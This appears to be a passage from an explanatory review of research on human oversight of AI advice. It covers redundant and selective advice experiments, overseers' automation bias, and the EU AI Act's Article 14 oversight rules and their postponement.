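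*Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* (2006) reports two further studies of this strategy, under the name "divide-and-conquer". In the first, people gave weight to the advice, to the information the model had used and to the information it lacked. Giving weight to the information the model had already used made their judgments worse. In the second, judgments improved as people followed the strategy more closely, and instruction combined with a support feature encouraged them to use it. As with dilution, instruction may work better when the system also changes how people do the task.

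If a model has weighed its inputs properly, a user who has its advice doesn't need the inputs as well. Showing both can lead the user to count the same facts twice. But someone who has to catch the model's mistakes can't ignore its inputs. A reasonable compromise is for the user to check that the inputs are correct and that the model can handle that kind of case, without weighing the same facts again.

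### Paying for redundant support

Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues (2025), in *Normative or Confirmative*, studied whether people recognize redundant support when they have to spend points to get it. They analysed data from 456 people who played a physician deciding which patients needed treatment. Participants saw a number describing each patient's condition, and a higher number meant the patient was more likely to need treatment. Before some blocks of 40 patients, they could buy access, using points, to a system that also advised for or against treatment.

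Depending on the group, the system was right 68%, 77% or 84% of the time, and its data ranged from independent of the participant's number to perfectly correlated with it. The odds of buying a fully redundant system were about a fifth of the odds of buying an independent one. Most people therefore seem to have noticed the redundancy, although some still paid for a system that repeated what they knew.

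The researchers measured accuracy as sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between patients who need treatment and patients who do not. The highest sensitivity that a user can reach with an independent system that answers yes or no is about

√(user² + system² − 0.3 × user × system)

Participants could reach a sensitivity of 1.5 using only their own number, and the best system had a sensitivity of 2, so the maximum from combining them was 2.3. The statistical model implies that buyers of this system reached about 2.3 when its data were independent and 1.6 when they were fully redundant. For the least accurate system, the estimates are about 1.6 with independent data and 1.4 with redundant data. Participants without a system averaged 1.5, so a weak and redundant system may have made its users perform worse than they would have with no system.

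The figures for full redundancy are uncertain. Buyers chose the system themselves, so they may have differed from other participants. The paper describes three levels of sensitivity, but its equation would make every fully redundant system exactly as sensitive as the participant's own number.

Redundancy also made the system's mistakes harder to detect. A redundant system tended to recommend unnecessary treatment for patients whose numbers were misleadingly high, so the participant had no evidence against the advice. Yet users of the least accurate system trusted it most when it was fully redundant, rating their trust at 3.9 out of 10 on average, versus 3.5 when it was independent. They may have felt reassured because the advice agreed with what they already knew.

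A smaller experiment found less evidence that people recognize redundancy. In *Choose and Use*, Ben Yaakov and Meyer (2024) let 75 engineering students buy up to two systems. Some students were offered two independent systems and others one independent and one fully redundant system, but their purchases did not differ significantly. An ideal user would have expected 75 points per block with no system, 70 with only the redundant one and 82 with one independent system. Students who bought two independent systems averaged 77 points, compared with 66 for those who bought one of each, but they also reported a higher workload. The larger experiment gave everyone free practice with the system, which may have helped them notice the redundancy before they had to pay.

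### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Giving advice only when users are likely to need it could leave them less to filter. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 50 real criminal defendants and estimated the risk that each would break the terms of their pretrial release. An algorithm had also estimated these risks, and the researchers knew which defendants had broken the terms.

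Noti and Chen trained a second program, the advising policy, on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment. It used the case, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first answer to predict whether the algorithm was closer to the truth than the participant. If it predicted that the algorithm was closer, the participant saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their answer. Otherwise the first answer was final. Other groups saw the algorithm's estimate always, never or at random. For the last group, the researchers used the actual outcomes to show the estimate only when it was better than the participant's first answer, to find out how much a perfect policy could achieve.

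The first two columns of figures in the table are accuracy scores with a maximum of 1. The quadratic score penalizes large errors more heavily. In the last two columns, an estimate above 30% counts as high risk.

| When participants saw advice | Quadratic score | Linear score | Violators rated low risk | Others rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | 36% | 53% |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 42% | 38% |
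| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 | 44% | 39% |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 | 51% | 23% |
| Only when it was better | 0.825 | 0.653 | 38% | 20% |

People who saw advice only when the policy predicted it would help were more accurate than those who always saw it, although they saw it for only 37% of defendants. They did slightly worse than the algorithm alone on the quadratic score, where it scored about 0.80, and slightly better on the linear score, where it scored about 0.60. Even with selective advice, whether the human contribution improved accuracy depends on the measure.

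The policy also changed the kind of mistakes people made. They wrongly rated far fewer defendants as high-risk, but they missed half of those who went on to break the terms. A court that considered missed violations much worse than false alarms might therefore prefer to show the advice every time. With perfect timing, the gain came without the additional missed violations, so a better policy might avoid most of them.

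Participants also paid more attention to advice when they saw less of it. When advice was shown selectively, participants adopted the algorithm's exact estimate in 74% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 31% when advice was always shown. Some of this difference could be because selective advice came at better times, but among people who saw advice at random, those who happened to see less of it also followed it more often. Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment partly supports this finding, because confident users were more accepting of selective advice, though that system chose at random when to give it.

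Constant advice may also make people less able to correct the system. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates learned to avoid zero almost entirely. People without advice chose zero 10.5% of the time, and these estimates were more accurate than their average. People given selective advice still chose zero, and with the same advantage in accuracy. However, the participants were not judges, and they had to answer before the system could determine whether to advise them, which in practice would add time to every case.

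### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

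These rules do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for selecting job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

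Most of the abilities listed in Article 14 would help an overseer reject wrong advice. The article sets no minimum for how accurate the overseer and the system must be together, and it doesn't mention the harm of overriding correct advice. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a check that lowers overall accuracy could still serve that aim by preventing the worst mistakes. To find out whether it does, an organisation would have to weigh the harm from accepting wrong advice against the harm from overriding correct advice.

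*Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the duty to make overseers aware of their bias is difficult to enforce. It also criticizes the law for focusing on providers and neglecting other causes of the bias, including the system's design and the context in which people use it.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Check the box!* that passively approving a system's output falls short of human oversight and that the overseer must actively examine each case.

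### Whether overseers can do it

Kupfer and colleagues also tested two ways of encouraging people to check the system's output. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants for each of two positions. For each position, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it had not recognized an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

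One group received a warning that the system could make mistakes. Another read that the law required them to verify its assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning. The warning led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. Neither group chose significantly better applicants than people with only basic instructions, although those who received the warning thought they had made better decisions.

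People who checked more chose better applicants, but this may be because conscientious or able participants did both. The experiment had about thirty people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit of the warning. Still, the result suggests that making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, may raise their confidence more than their accuracy.

Giving overseers more information is not a reliable remedy either. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, more information about the system's assessments did not help students tell whether its information was accurate.

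In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people were right 67.2% of the time when the language model was right and 21.8% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, people using the model would be more accurate than the model alone only if it were right less than about 40% of the time. The test was hard because the questions were deliberately difficult. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI rarely misled the experts, but they more often missed useful help, a problem that matters more as the system improves.

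An organisation can estimate *a* and *r* for its own overseers from cases whose correct answers it later learns, but it needs many such cases. Suppose a doctor rejects 10 out of 300 correct diagnoses, or 1 in 30. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 6%, so if the system is right 90% of the time, even 300 correct diagnoses may be too few to tell whether the check helps. At that accuracy, the doctor would also see only about 33 wrong diagnoses, too few to estimate *r* precisely. The organisation could insert extra wrong diagnoses, but seeing many of them might make doctors more suspicious than they are in ordinary work.
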